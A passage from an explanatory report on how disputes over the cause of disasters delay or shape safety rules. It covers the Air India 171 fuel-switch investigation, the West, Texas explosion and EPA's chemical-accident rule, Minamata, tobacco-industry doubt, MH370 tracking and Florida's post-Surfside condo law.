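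India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found in a preliminary report, published a month after the crash, that the switches had gone from RUN to CUTOFF "one after another with a time gap of 1 second" (quoted by DW). One pilot asked the other about the cutoff, and the other answered that he hadn't done it. Someone then moved the switches back to RUN. Ryan (2026) recounts in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* that one engine began to recover, while the other had relit but not recovered when the recorder stopped. The investigators did not say which pilot was speaking or why the switches had moved.

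The crash investigators did mention an FAA bulletin from December 2018. According to ThePrint's *Air India crash spotlights 2018 advisory on Boeing switches*, airlines flying 737s had found some fuel switches installed with the locking feature disengaged, which would let a switch move without being pulled up first. The 787 has switches of the same design. The FAA suggested inspections but did not consider the problem unsafe enough for an airworthiness directive. Air India told investigators it had not done the inspections because they were not mandatory, NDTV reported. The airline had replaced the module containing the crashed aircraft's switches in 2019 and 2023, for reasons it said were unrelated to the switches (Business Today, 2025).

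Three accounts of the crash now compete:

| Account | Who supports it | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot moved the switches deliberately | US investigators, according to unnamed sources | Better mental health care for pilots, or a design that resists a cutoff just after take-off |
| A lock failed and something knocked the switches | No major party, though the 2018 bulletin keeps it in discussion | Compulsory inspection or redesign of the locks |
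| An electrical failure cut the fuel | The Federation of Indian Pilots | Changes to the 787's electrical system |

According to *Indien*, FAA head Bryan Bedford said in July 2025 that he was very confident the fuel control unit had no mechanical problem, and he also ruled out an accidental knock. He may well be right, but his agency had approved the aircraft and had chosen not to make the 2018 inspections compulsory.

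In June 2026, the pilots' federation claimed that an electrical failure led to the Air India crash. It cited reports of flickering cabin lights and the aircraft's history of electrical trouble, and asked for a new investigation (Mehta, 2026, *Pilots' body claims electric failure led to Air India Boeing crash*). The flickering is weak evidence because the engines drive the main generators, so the lights would probably flicker after a fuel cutoff whatever its cause. The cockpit exchange also counts against the federation's claim, since one pilot apparently saw that the engines' fuel was off and thought his colleague had done it. But the data recorder stores only an electrical signal from each switch, so a false signal is conceivable. The recorded data should show whether electrical trouble began before the switches changed position, but the federation doesn't have access to all of it.

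In late July 2026 India's junior aviation minister, Murlidhar Mohol, told parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel control switch and its locking notches had found "no abnormality". The switch probably came from a different 787 than the one that crashed as flight 171, although IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) presented the result as a finding about the crashed aircraft. According to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026), India's aviation regulator ordered the test after a pilot reported a faulty switch on a 787 that had flown from London to Bengaluru on 2 February 2026. IANS also dates the order to a grounding that February, eight months after the crash. The result therefore shows that one suspect switch had a sound lock, but not what condition flight 171's locks were in. Boeing did the testing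 and was still inspecting the rest of the module.

International rules call for a final report within a year where possible, but none had appeared on the Air India crash in Ahmedabad by 18 November 2026, more than 17 months after it happened. In July, the government had promised India's Supreme Court a sealed draft by early October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). On 18 November, it told the court that the investigation was nearly over and asked for another two to three weeks to follow international protocols (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*).

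People close to the investigation explain the delay differently. A source told Reuters in June that work on the engines was unfinished, according to Ryan. *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready* (Lalitha, 2026) cites another source, who blamed the "massive criticism" of the preliminary report. If the second source is right, the dispute is delaying the report that might end it. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that the captain's father and a campaign group have asked the Supreme Court to supervise an independent investigation, and that the court has asked the government to let the pilots' federation send its material to the investigators. A careful investigator would want to answer that material, which would take time.

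Two days after the preliminary report, India's regulator gave airlines a week to inspect the fuel switches on their 737s and 787s, according to Bloomberg's *India Orders Fuel-Switch Check on Boeing Jets After Report* (2025). The FAA had suggested roughly the same check in 2018 but had not required it. Air India found no problems. The preliminary report recommended no action by operators or manufacturers of the 787 or its engines, according to Fortune (2025). When a member of parliament asked about interim safety recommendations for both, the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) pointed to the investigation already under way.

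### Did the disputes block fixes or only slow them?

The table shows the time from each crash to the official finding on its cause, and from that finding to the order or rule that made the main fix compulsory. For United 585, the finding is the NTSB's revised one from 2001. Airlines often had years to comply after the order or rule was issued.

| Crash | Crash to finding (years) | Finding to main fix (years) | Main fix |
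|---|---|---|---|
| United 585, 1991 | 10.1 | 1.6 | New rudder system, 2002 |
| USAir 427, 1994 | 4.5 | 3.6 | New rudder system, 2002 |
| TWA 800, 1996 | 4.1 | 7.9 | Fuel-tank rule, 2008 |
| EgyptAir 990, 1999 | 2.4 | None | None aimed at the NTSB's finding |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Revised MCAS, 2020 |
| Air India 171, 2025 | Over 1.4, no report by 18 November 2026 | None yet | None yet |

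Disputes over the cause do not explain every long delay in the table. The longest gap between a finding and a fix followed TWA 800, after officials had stopped arguing about whether a missile brought the plane down. The figures also leave out partial fixes, such as the 1997 rudder valve, which came almost two years before the NTSB's finding.

ValuJet flight 592 gives some idea of how quickly safety rules can follow a crash when its cause is undisputed. In May 1996, two months before TWA 800, the plane caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. The airline and its maintenance contractor fought over who was to blame, but everyone soon accepted that oxygen generators had started a fire in the cargo hold. The FAA required smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds in February 1998, 21 months after the crash. The main rule prompted by TWA 800 took 12 years. Part of the difference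 is technical, because manufacturers already sold fire suppression systems for cargo holds, while nobody yet had an affordable inerting system for airliners.

EgyptAir 990 is the only one of the four older cases in which the dispute may have blocked a fix. But the NTSB could have recommended a two-person rule without Egypt's agreement. It also had little basis for a recommendation about pilots' mental health, because it had not determined why the relief officer acted as he did.

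The 737 MAX suggests that a dispute does the most harm in the first months, when a regulator has to choose between a cheap measure and an expensive one. After the Lion Air crash, everyone agreed that something should change. Boeing was already working on a software fix, so the dispute affected how much risk people ran while they waited for it. Attention to the crew made a page in the flight manual look like a reasonable stopgap. If the FAA had treated the design as the main cause in November 2018, its argument for grounding the aircraft would have been much stronger, and the passengers on the Ethiopian flight might have lived.

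A second crash did more to make regulators act than settling the dispute over the cause did. The FAA grounded the MAX after its second crash, before any final report on the Lion Air crash. Boeing redesigned the 737's rudder in 1997, after the USAir crash and a 1996 incident in which an Eastwind Airlines crew briefly lost control of a 737 near Richmond and survived to describe it. However, all of these cases are famous partly because their disputes were so bitter. Less famous disputes may have ended without a new rule or a second crash to reopen the question.

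### Cameras in the cockpit

A flight data recorder can show that a switch changed position, but not who moved it or whether anyone did. In April 2000 the NTSB asked the FAA to require crash-protected image recorders in airliner cockpits, citing EgyptAir 990 among other crashes. It asked again in 2015. The FAA has set technical standards for these recorders but has not required airlines to install them.

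Cockpit video established the cause within days after SpaceShipTwo, a privately built spaceplane, broke up over California in October 2014. It showed the co-pilot, who died, unlocking the movable tail too early. Nine months later the NTSB nevertheless put the main responsibility on the company that had built the craft, because it had not protected against a single human error, and asked for a better design.

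Cockpit video would be most useful for a crash like Air India 171, where it could show whether anyone touched the fuel switches. For EgyptAir 990, it would have shown who pushed the controls but not why. It would have helped explain the 737 rudder accidents only if the camera had captured the pilots' feet, and it would not have helped explain the explosion on TWA 800.

Pilots' unions have opposed cockpit video recorders for decades. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, argues that cameras would invade pilots' privacy, that viewers could misread the footage, and that airlines would improve safety more by spending the money on better flight data. Pilots also fear that someone will leak the footage, or that an employer or prosecutor will use it against them. American law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit recordings, but this ban doesn't bind foreign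 courts or officials who talk to journalists.

The aftermath of the Air India crash gives pilots some reason to worry. Unnamed sources soon told reporters that the captain had cut off the fuel and that the cockpit recording supported this, while the public had only a paraphrase of one exchange. But the episode also supports the case for cameras, since footage could have cleared the captain if the sources were wrong. Willie Walsh, the head of the airlines' trade association IATA, said in July 2025 that video might well have helped the investigators. The unions' preferred alternative would also help somewhat, since a separate sensor on each fuel switch could show whether it had physically moved, though not who moved it.

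Cockpit footage might still fail to convince people who distrust the investigators, because they would probably never see it. The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reports that India's investigators have told the Supreme Court that the law absolutely prohibits them from disclosing cockpit voice or image recordings to the public or to any outside committee. In September 2026 the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a campaign group, accused the investigators of lacking transparency (The New Indian Express, *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB*, 2026). The captain's father and the other petitioners argue that nobody can trust the investigation without independent access to the voice recording. A camera would have given them a second recording to request. A judge or an expert accepted by both sides could watch such footage in private,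 but India's investigators say their rules don't allow an outside committee to do even that.

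## How do opponents of a rule use doubt about the cause?

Opponents of a rule sometimes use a doubt that somebody else raised, and sometimes create the doubt themselves, for example by hiding evidence. After a fertilizer explosion in the town of West, Texas, in 2013, American chemical companies used a doubt raised by others, which helped them delay a safety rule by about a year and a half. The Japanese company Chisso created doubt itself while its factory was poisoning people around Minamata with mercury. It kept the process responsible running for almost nine years after researchers had identified the poison.

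### The explosion in West

On the evening of 17 April 2013, someone reported a fire at West Fertilizer, a farm supplier in a town of 2,800 people. Its plywood bins held as much as 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode in a very hot fire. The volunteer firefighters didn't realise this, and worried only about two tanks of anhydrous ammonia, which gives off a poisonous vapour. The ammonium nitrate blew up 22 minutes after the first report. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters or other emergency responders, and injured more than 260, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. It also damaged 142 houses, a nursing home and two schools beyond repair.

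Investigators had to explain what started the fire and why it turned into an explosion. The federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concentrated on the explosion. Ammonium nitrate is more likely to detonate when it is confined or contaminated with dirt, grain or oil, and the board found both conditions at West. The building was wooden and had no sprinklers, and the law did not require them.

Two of the board's investigators thought the fire was an accident, possibly started by faulty wiring. But one of them, Johnnie Banks, told the Center for Public Integrity that their main question was why 15 people had died. He blamed three things that didn't depend on how the fire began: poor storage, firefighters' ignorance of the danger, and the decision to allow houses and schools so close to the site.

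### A rule that left out the explosive

The main federal rule on chemical accidents is the Risk Management Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created in 1996. It applies to sites that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical, and requires them to assess hazards, take precautions and plan for emergencies. In July 2012, nine months before the explosion, a coalition of unions and environmental groups asked EPA to require these sites to use safer technology where feasible. After the explosion, President Obama ordered a review of the program.

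EPA published the revised rule on 13 January 2017, a week before President Obama left office. It required companies to investigate accidents more thoroughly, hire outside auditors after serious ones and consider safer technology. Companies also had to plan and practise with local emergency responders, and tell the public more about their chemicals.

Opponents also had a reasonable objection unrelated to West, which was that EPA couldn't estimate how much damage the rule would prevent. *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), a D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling on the rule, recounts that EPA put the damage from chemical releases at the sites themselves at $274.7 million a year and the cost of its proposal at $131.2 million. If avoiding that damage had been the only benefit, the rule would have had to prevent about 48% of it to pay for itself. EPA did note that its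 damage figure left out other losses, such as the cost of emergency response and the fall in nearby property values.

The revised rule did not cover ammonium nitrate. EPA had originally left the fertilizer off its list because the agency didn't consider it toxic or flammable, and in 2017 EPA said other agencies' rules already dealt with its storage. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019) records that the board asked EPA in January 2016 to add ammonium nitrate and that EPA planned no immediate action. In March 2019 the board closed the request and marked EPA's response as unacceptable.

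The rule might still have helped in West. The program already covered West Fertilizer because of its ammonia tanks, so the rule would have required the company to give local planners any information relevant to an emergency. A good planner would have asked what else was in the building. But the rule would not have changed how the company stored its ammonium nitrate.

In 2015 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, tried to deal with sites like West Fertilizer more directly by announcing that an exemption for retailers did not cover businesses selling chemicals in bulk. Two trade groups, the Fertilizer Institute and the Agricultural Retailers Association, persuaded a court that OSHA should have gone through a formal rulemaking, and OSHA gave up. Their argument was purely about procedure and did not depend on doubt about the cause of the fire.

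### The firearms bureau calls it arson

On 11 May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. Three years earlier, the ATF and the Texas fire marshal had called the cause undetermined. The ATF now said it had tested and eliminated every viable accidental and natural explanation. It offered a reward for information, but ten years after the explosion prosecutors had charged nobody.

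Critics objected that the ATF had reached its finding by elimination, a method fire investigators call "negative corpus", and had not explained publicly how anyone had set the fire. The standard American guide to fire investigation rejected the method in 2011, on the grounds that it produces a hypothesis nobody can test. It also works badly when evidence is missing, and the explosion in West had left a crater nearly 30 metres wide. The ATF could reply that it had carried out hundreds of interviews and laboratory fire tests, and that it had to keep some evidence secret while it looked for a suspect.

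The reliability of an arson finding depends heavily on the tests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one in five fires like this is arson, and the tests wrongly rule out the true cause in one in ten accidental fires. Out of 100 fires, investigators would correctly identify 20 as arson and wrongly add eight accidents, so 71% of their arson findings would be right. If so much evidence had burned that the tests missed the true cause in three in ten accidental fires, investigators would wrongly add 24 accidents, and only 45% of their arson findings would be right.

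The ATF had no obvious stake in the chemical rule, and nobody has shown that industry influenced its finding. The doubt about the cause was therefore genuine, even if the evidence for the finding was weak.

### How the finding became a reason for delay

The ATF's announcement came two days before the deadline for public comments on the proposed chemical rule. The timing mattered because, under the Clean Air Act, EPA must reconsider a finished rule if someone raises an objection of "central relevance" that they could not practicably have raised in time. EPA can suspend the rule for up to three months while it reconsiders.

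In February and March 2017, soon after President Trump took office, EPA received three petitions to reconsider the rule. One came from a coalition that included the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. Another came from 11 states, including Texas. EPA suspended the rule for 90 days and then proposed delaying it another 20 months.

Many supporters of the delay argued that the arson finding undermined the basis for the rule, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017), the order that delayed it. Some added that the ATF had left them too little time to comment properly. Opponents of the delay, including an association of firefighters, criticised the finding itself. They also pointed out that several of the groups asking for reconsideration had mentioned the finding in their comments on the rule, so it could hardly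 have been impracticable to raise.

EPA answered, reasonably, that a few scattered mentions did not mean the public could have discussed the finding's significance in two days. EPA also said that whether the ATF had reached its finding properly was outside the scope of the decision. That was less reasonable, because EPA was relying on the finding as a reason for delay.

EPA said only that it needed time to consider comments about arson. It never claimed that arson made the rule a mistake. Opponents who want a delay can therefore get one with a weak doubt, because they only have to show that the doubt deserves discussion.

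Besides arson, opponents argued that publishing information about chemicals would help terrorists, that the rule would burden small-town emergency services, and that EPA had not shown that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs. One trade association cited EPA data showing that reportable accidents had fallen by more than 60% between 2004 and 2013 under the old rule. If that figure is right, it is a better argument against the new rule than any claim about one fire in Texas.

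### What the appeals court decided

On 17 August 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the 20-month delay. Its first reason was that Congress had limited such suspensions to three months, and EPA could not avoid the limit by citing its general power to make rules. That reason alone would have been enough to end the delay, even if the ATF had never announced anything.

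The court also found EPA's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without an adequate explanation. EPA had argued that the delay would spare companies the substantial cost of preparing to comply, but also that it would barely affect safety because most of the deadlines were years away. The judges replied that these arguments were inconsistent, because if companies would otherwise have been preparing, the delay was holding up their preparations.

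The court then addressed arson, first noting that West was only one of many accidents EPA had cited. The others supported the rule even if an arsonist caused the West fire. They included the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers, and a 2011 explosion in Hawaii that killed five people disposing of fireworks.

Second, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that arson might matter to some of the accident-prevention provisions, but they still called it "irrelevant to the emergency-response and information-sharing provisions". Because 12 of the dead were emergency responders, the judges thought arson was a weak excuse for delaying measures meant to protect them.

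The second step separates the parts of the rule that help regardless of the fire's cause from those whose value depends on the cause. The table does the same for the whole rule, as if it had covered ammonium nitrate. The entries are rough judgements and go further than the court did.

| Part of the 2017 rule | If the fire was an accident | If someone set it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigations and outside audits | Useful | Less useful, though an auditor might still object to wooden bins |
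| Considering safer technology | Useful | Useful, because a less explosive product does less harm in any fire |
| Planning and practising with emergency responders | Useful | Useful |
| Public information about chemicals | Useful to neighbours | Useful to neighbours, but perhaps also to an arsonist |

Only the first and last rows change much. On the last row, the court may have gone slightly too far, because a deliberate fire is some reason to consider who learns where dangerous chemicals are. But EPA had not concluded that the rule would increase security risks, and a court can't uphold an agency's decision for a reason the agency hasn't adopted.

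Texas took the security argument much further. Seven months after the explosion, the state fire marshal put a map of ammonium nitrate sites online. Two attorneys general later ruled that the locations were secret, and the map disappeared. But another Texas agency publishes the full addresses of businesses licensed to sell fertilizer. The Center for Public Integrity also notes that the Oklahoma City bombers, whose 1995 attack prompted much of this caution, bought their ammonium nitrate under an alias rather than stealing it.

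### What happened to the rule afterwards

The court's decision helped supporters of the rule only briefly. The court described its holding as narrow and said that EPA could still change the rule by the normal procedure. EPA did so in late 2019, removing the requirements for outside audits and safer technology and weakening others. It estimated that the changes would save companies $88 million a year. Most of the 2017 requirements never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

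The Biden administration restored many of them in March 2024 and added rules on matters such as natural hazards and workers' participation in safety decisions. A year later, the second Trump administration announced it would reconsider the 2024 rule. This time EPA stressed cost and national security, and its head, Lee Zeldin, said the rule made chemical sites more vulnerable to attack.

The resulting proposal appeared in February 2026. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the changes. Existing sites would no longer have to assess safer technology. EPA would either drop the requirement for outside audits or keep it only for sites with two accidents in five years. Companies would no longer have to give information directly to people living nearby, and EPA would publish some of it online instead. EPA's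 *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the proposal itself, estimates savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year, mostly at sites that would no longer have to adopt safer technology.

EPA's proposal relies on doubt about whether the rule works, not doubt about what caused a fire. EPA wants to remove burdens where there is "not specific data available" to show that the requirements reduce accidents. But the government has repeatedly cancelled these requirements before companies had to meet them, and most of the deadlines set in 2024 don't fall until May 2027. Nobody can have collected national data on requirements that have never applied. EPA could answer that New Jersey has required reviews of safer technology for years, so supporters could look for evidence there.

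The rollback appears not to have been made final by early December 2026. Spencer Fane reported in August that EPA had received about 31,000 comments and was expected to finish the rule late in the year, and that companies must follow the existing requirements until then. The Office of Management and Budget lists it as a proposed rule in the federal regulatory agenda. Earthjustice, an environmental law firm whose lawyers argued against the delay in 2018, still described it as a proposal on 24 September in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

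Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths since 2004 at sites covered by EPA's chemical safety program. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its totals come from companies' own reports. Even if the 113 deaths include all 15 in West, Texas, the other 98 happened elsewhere, so the case for a chemical safety rule never depended on how one fire started. EPA still has not added ammonium nitrate to the program's list of chemicals.

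### Minamata

Chisso's factory in Minamata, Japan, made acetaldehyde, a chemical used to produce plastics. It used mercury to speed up the reaction and released its waste into the bay. In May 1956 Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, reported an unknown disease of the nervous system to the local health office. Patients lost their sense of touch, part of their vision and control of their movements, and many died. Cats that ate fish from the bay had convulsions.

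Researchers at Kumamoto University soon suspected that fish and shellfish were carrying the poison, but they didn't know what it was. They considered manganese, selenium and thallium. In 1957 the prefecture asked whether it could ban the sale of fish from the bay. The health ministry said the food safety law did not apply, because there was no clear evidence that all the fish there were poisonous. A ban would have protected people who stopped eating the fish, whichever of the suspected metals was responsible.

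In July 1959 the university's researchers announced that the poison was organic mercury. The symptoms matched those of earlier mercury poisonings, and mercury levels in the bay's mud were highest near the factory's outlet. Chisso had also unintentionally provided some evidence in September 1958, when it moved its discharge from the bay to the mouth of the Minamata River. Within months, people living near the river mouth fell ill.

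Meanwhile, in his own experiment, Hosokawa fed a cat, known as number 400, food mixed with waste from the acetaldehyde process. In October 1959 the cat developed the symptoms of the disease. He told the company's managers, who stopped him from continuing and kept the result secret. The result became widely known only in 1970, when he testified from his hospital bed in a lawsuit brought by patients.

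Chisso could fairly have said that one sick cat doesn't prove much, but a company that wanted the truth would have repeated the experiment with more cats.

In public, Chisso argued that it used inorganic mercury, while the researchers had blamed an organic form. This was a real gap in the evidence until the early 1960s, when the Kumamoto researchers found methylmercury, an organic form, in the factory's waste. A director of Japan's chemical industry association suggested instead that explosives dumped at the end of the war had leaked into the bay. A Tokyo professor, Raisaku Kiyoura, blamed amines, compounds that form in rotting fish. Neither theory explained why the disease had appeared at the river mouth after the factory's waste was sent there.

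These theories could protect Chisso even if they convinced no one that it was innocent, because no ministry had to order the factory to stop while the source of the mercury was officially undecided. In November 1959 a health ministry advisory council agreed that an organic mercury compound was the main cause of the disease, but it did not say where the mercury came from. The ministry then dissolved the group that had investigated the cause.

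Chisso also took steps that made the problem look solved. In December 1959 it opened a wastewater treatment plant that was not designed to remove organic mercury. The same month it signed an agreement to pay patients small sums as "sympathy money". In return, the patients gave up any right to further compensation, even if the company later turned out to be responsible. A court threw out that clause in 1973.

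In 1965 doctors found the same disease among people who ate fish from the Agano River in Niigata, hundreds of kilometres away. Another company, Showa Denko, had been making acetaldehyde upstream with a similar process. It blamed farm pesticides that had supposedly washed into the river after a 1964 earthquake, and a court rejected this explanation in 1971. If the government had controlled mercury from acetaldehyde factories after the 1959 finding, it would probably have prevented much of the Niigata outbreak.

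The Japanese government recognised in September 1968 that methylmercury from Chisso's factory had caused the disease in Minamata. Chisso had stopped using the acetaldehyde process that produced the methylmercury four months earlier, so the recognition did not reduce its production. The authorities eventually certified about 3,000 people as victims of the two outbreaks, and tens of thousands more received some form of relief.

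Economic interests also helped delay action against the factory. The town depended on Chisso for jobs and taxes, and the government wanted the chemical industry to grow. But Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the state had acted illegally by failing to restrict the factory's waste water from January 1960 onward. On that view, officials knew enough by the end of 1959 that the remaining doubt did not excuse their failure to act.

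### The tobacco model

The American tobacco industry is the best documented case of companies creating doubt, because lawsuits later forced it to release millions of pages of internal documents. In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they advertised in hundreds of newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health.

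Much of the research that tobacco companies paid for was sound, but it often dealt with other possible causes of cancer or with basic biology. The companies could then say that scientists were still investigating. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

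Companies can create doubt without falsifying anything by publishing only some of their results. Suppose a coach crashed on a mountain road, and its manufacturer tests the coach's brake design ten times on the same hill. If the design is weak, the brakes fade in 70% of tests, and if it's sound, they fade in 5%. The brakes fade in seven of the ten tests, and the manufacturer publishes only the other three.

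Three good results will badly mislead an outsider who thinks there were no other tests. The chance of three good results in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, if the brake design is weak, and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, if it's sound. If she first thought that a weak design and a sound one were equally likely, she would now be 97% sure that the brakes were sound. Seeing all ten results would have made her almost certain that they were weak.

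### How to tell the two apart

The clearest sign that a company is creating doubt is that it privately has evidence against its public claims. Chisso's managers knew about Hosokawa's cat experiment, and tobacco executives knew what their own scientists thought of smoking. Outsiders usually learn of such evidence only when a court orders a company to open its files or an employee talks, so a regulator who waits for it will usually act too late. Hosokawa's result took 11 years to become public.

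Some other signs are visible earlier, though each of them can mislead:

- **Who raised the doubt.** The ATF had nothing to gain from its arson finding, while people close to the chemical industry proposed the rival theories about Minamata. But an interested party may still be right.
- **Whether anyone tests the rival theory.** Someone who believed in the explosives theory could have searched the bay for them, or asked why the disease spread when the outlet moved. A theory whose supporters never try to check it is probably there for some other purpose.
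- **What would satisfy the doubters.** An honest critic can usually describe evidence that would change her mind. The tobacco companies went on asking for more research however much they got.
- **Whether the doubt bears on the rule.** An arsonist in West would be no reason to stop firefighters from learning what is inside a building.

The last sign is the most useful because applying it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. The appeals court asked whether arson was a good reason to delay the whole rule. It could answer that from published documents, without asking whether the chemical companies sincerely believed the arson finding.

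Opponents of the chemical rule emphasised arson in 2017, and EPA emphasised security and cost in 2025. This change is weaker evidence than it seems that arson was only a pretext, because companies had objected on grounds of cost and security from the beginning. People often have several honest reasons for opposing something, and they lead with whichever seems strongest at the time.

### Companies may contest weak findings

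Companies have a right to challenge findings that could cost them millions, and the public sometimes benefits when they do. The Kumamoto researchers suspected three wrong metals before they settled on mercury. If the government had accepted the manganese theory in 1957 and ordered Chisso to remove only manganese from its waste, the company would have spent money and people would have kept falling ill. Chisso's question about inorganic mercury was also one the researchers needed to answer.

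The chemical companies also have a good defence for citing the announcement that the best-known accident behind the rule was a crime. It came from a federal bureau with its own fire laboratory, so it would have been odd for the companies not to mention it. They had no duty to make their opponents' argument that the finding was irrelevant to firefighters' training.

Supporters of a rule can also misuse a disaster. Environmental groups and unions wanted safer technology before the West explosion, and afterwards West became the leading example for a rule that did not cover the chemical that had exploded. The court recognized that the other accidents were a sounder basis for the rule. If supporters had relied more on those accidents from the start, the arson finding would have been less useful to their opponents.

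A company can fairly dispute a finding only if it also shares its own evidence. It may then say that a study is too small or that the researchers missed a step. Chisso could have met that standard in October 1959 by telling the Kumamoto researchers about the cat experiment.

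## Is the dispute the reason reform fails, or only a symptom?

A dispute over the cause of a disaster sometimes causes reform to fail, but cost usually matters more. Governments have made major safety rules while the cause was still unknown or disputed, and they have later weakened some of those rules without saying anything new about the cause. Doubt about the cause is probably most harmful when a rule is expensive enough for opponents to fight but not so expensive that it would fail anyway.

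### Tracking airliners after MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. More than four years later, the head of the official investigation said his team was "unable to determine the real cause" without the wreckage, according to Euronews (2018). The team couldn't rule out that a third party had intervened.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted a tracking standard in 2015 even though the disappearance of MH370 was still unexplained. The standard requires airlines to know the position of a large aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes (AIN, *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting*, 2015). Tracking is useful largely regardless of the cause, because it helps searchers find an aircraft whether a pilot, a hijacker or a fire brought it down. But it may fail if someone turns off the equipment that reports the position. MH370's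 transponder stopped transmitting about 40 minutes into the flight for reasons that remain unknown.

A 15-minute interval also leaves a large area of sea to search. An airliner cruising at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 159,000 square kilometres around its last reported position. ICAO later adopted a standard requiring new aircraft in distress to transmit their position at least once a minute, which reduces the distance to 15 kilometres and the circle to about 700 square kilometres.

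Airlines had to pay for tracking, and many resisted the timetable. IATA, their trade association, had proposed that they start within 12 months, but its members considered this burdensome, according to Bloomberg News' *Airlines skeptical of jet-tracking proposal* (2014). IATA's head, Tony Tyler, had warned that the industry expected to make only about $5.65 per passenger that year and needed an affordable solution, Wings reported. Some airlines also wanted more investigation into what had happened to MH370, according to Associations Now (2014).

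The objection to the timing was more effective than the objection about the cause. ICAO moved its tracking deadline from November 2016 to November 2018 after IATA and others questioned whether airlines could meet the earlier date, according to Aviation Week's *Hold steady on tracking deadline warns IATA as technology develops*.

The one-minute standard came later still, and its delays had nothing to do with why MH370 disappeared. ICAO postponed it from 2021 to 2023 after a survey of the industry's readiness (Aviation Today (2020)), and then to January 2025, citing the pandemic and the time needed for certification (ICAO). About 88 countries have told ICAO that they meet the standard, but the United States doesn't require it, according to the FAA's *Global Aeronautical Distress Safety System (GADSS)*. IATA expected about 750 aircraft to be in breach at some point in 2025. ATSB's *Aircraft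 tracking* notes that the standard will have little effect for decades, because airlines can keep flying older aircraft without the equipment.

### Florida's law on ageing buildings

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, partly collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. There had been no storm or explosion to explain it. Florida passed a building safety law 11 months later, while federal investigators were still examining two dozen possible explanations.

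The first attempt failed in March 2022. Legislators wanted regular inspections of older blocks, and the House also wanted to stop owners' associations from waiving the requirement to save for structural repairs. The Senate removed the savings requirement and passed the inspection requirement 38 to 0, according to the Miami Herald's *Many condo owners can't agree on funding reserves for repairs*. The House sponsor, Danny Perez, rejected the change, and the bill died.

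Perez told NBC Miami that waiving reserves was "part of the problem that caused the incident at Surfside". Jennifer Bradley, the Senate sponsor, replied that her version avoided "crushing financial burdens" on residents, and another senator worried about bankrupting people in their sixties and seventies. Inspections and savings both addressed neglected buildings, and nobody yet knew how far neglect explained the collapse. The difference in cost can explain why senators accepted inspections and removed savings, but uncertainty about the cause can't, because it applied to both.

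Two months later, in a special session, both chambers unanimously passed a law requiring inspections and reserves. It took effect six days after it was filed (Florida Senate, 2022). CAI, the lobby for owners' associations, supported it. As part of the compromise, associations could go on waiving reserves until the end of 2024.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, announced its technical findings in June 2026. NIST (2026) concluded that the building's safety margins had been too narrow from the start, mainly because its design departed badly from the codes of the day and its builders then departed from the design. Two connections between columns and the pool deck failed about three weeks before the collapse, overloading the remaining connections. The investigators found no specific event that triggered the failures. They thought long-term corrosion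 had most likely used up the remaining margin, according to NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026).

Florida's inspections target deterioration, so they only partly address these causes. Under the Florida Senate's *Mandatory structural inspections for condominium and cooperative buildings* (2026), an architect or engineer first examines the building by eye and must go further only after finding signs of substantial structural deterioration. The inspection is expressly not a check on compliance with the building code. A building with a dangerous design could therefore pass if its concrete showed no visible deterioration.

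The inspections might still have helped in Surfside. Under the current rule, the building would have needed one by the end of 2011, the year it turned 30, and an engineer who saw leaks and corrosion in the garage might have tested the pool deck. A measure aimed at one cause can be worth having even if legislators have missed the others.

Owners pay for the inspections and repairs, which made more sense when neglect looked like the main cause. The original lawsuit singled out the owners' association for deferring repairs. Donna DiMaggio Berger, a lawyer and lobbyist for such associations, argues that developers should share the cost because "safe buildings start with the people who build them", according to KPBS's *Five years after the Surfside condo collapse, killing 98, what's changed?* (2026). The federal findings strengthen her argument, so Florida may have charged the wrong people by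 acting early.

In June 2025 the governor signed another law relaxing the requirements, which gives associations more flexibility over reserves and eases some safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal's *DeSantis Signs Law Giving Condo Owners Some Relief, But Questions Remain* (2025). The Miami Herald reported that an association already making urgent repairs after an inspection can pause payments into its reserves for up to two years. Legislators relaxed the rules to help owners with the cost, a year before the investigators announced the cause of the collapse.

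### Dodd-Frank and a divided inquiry

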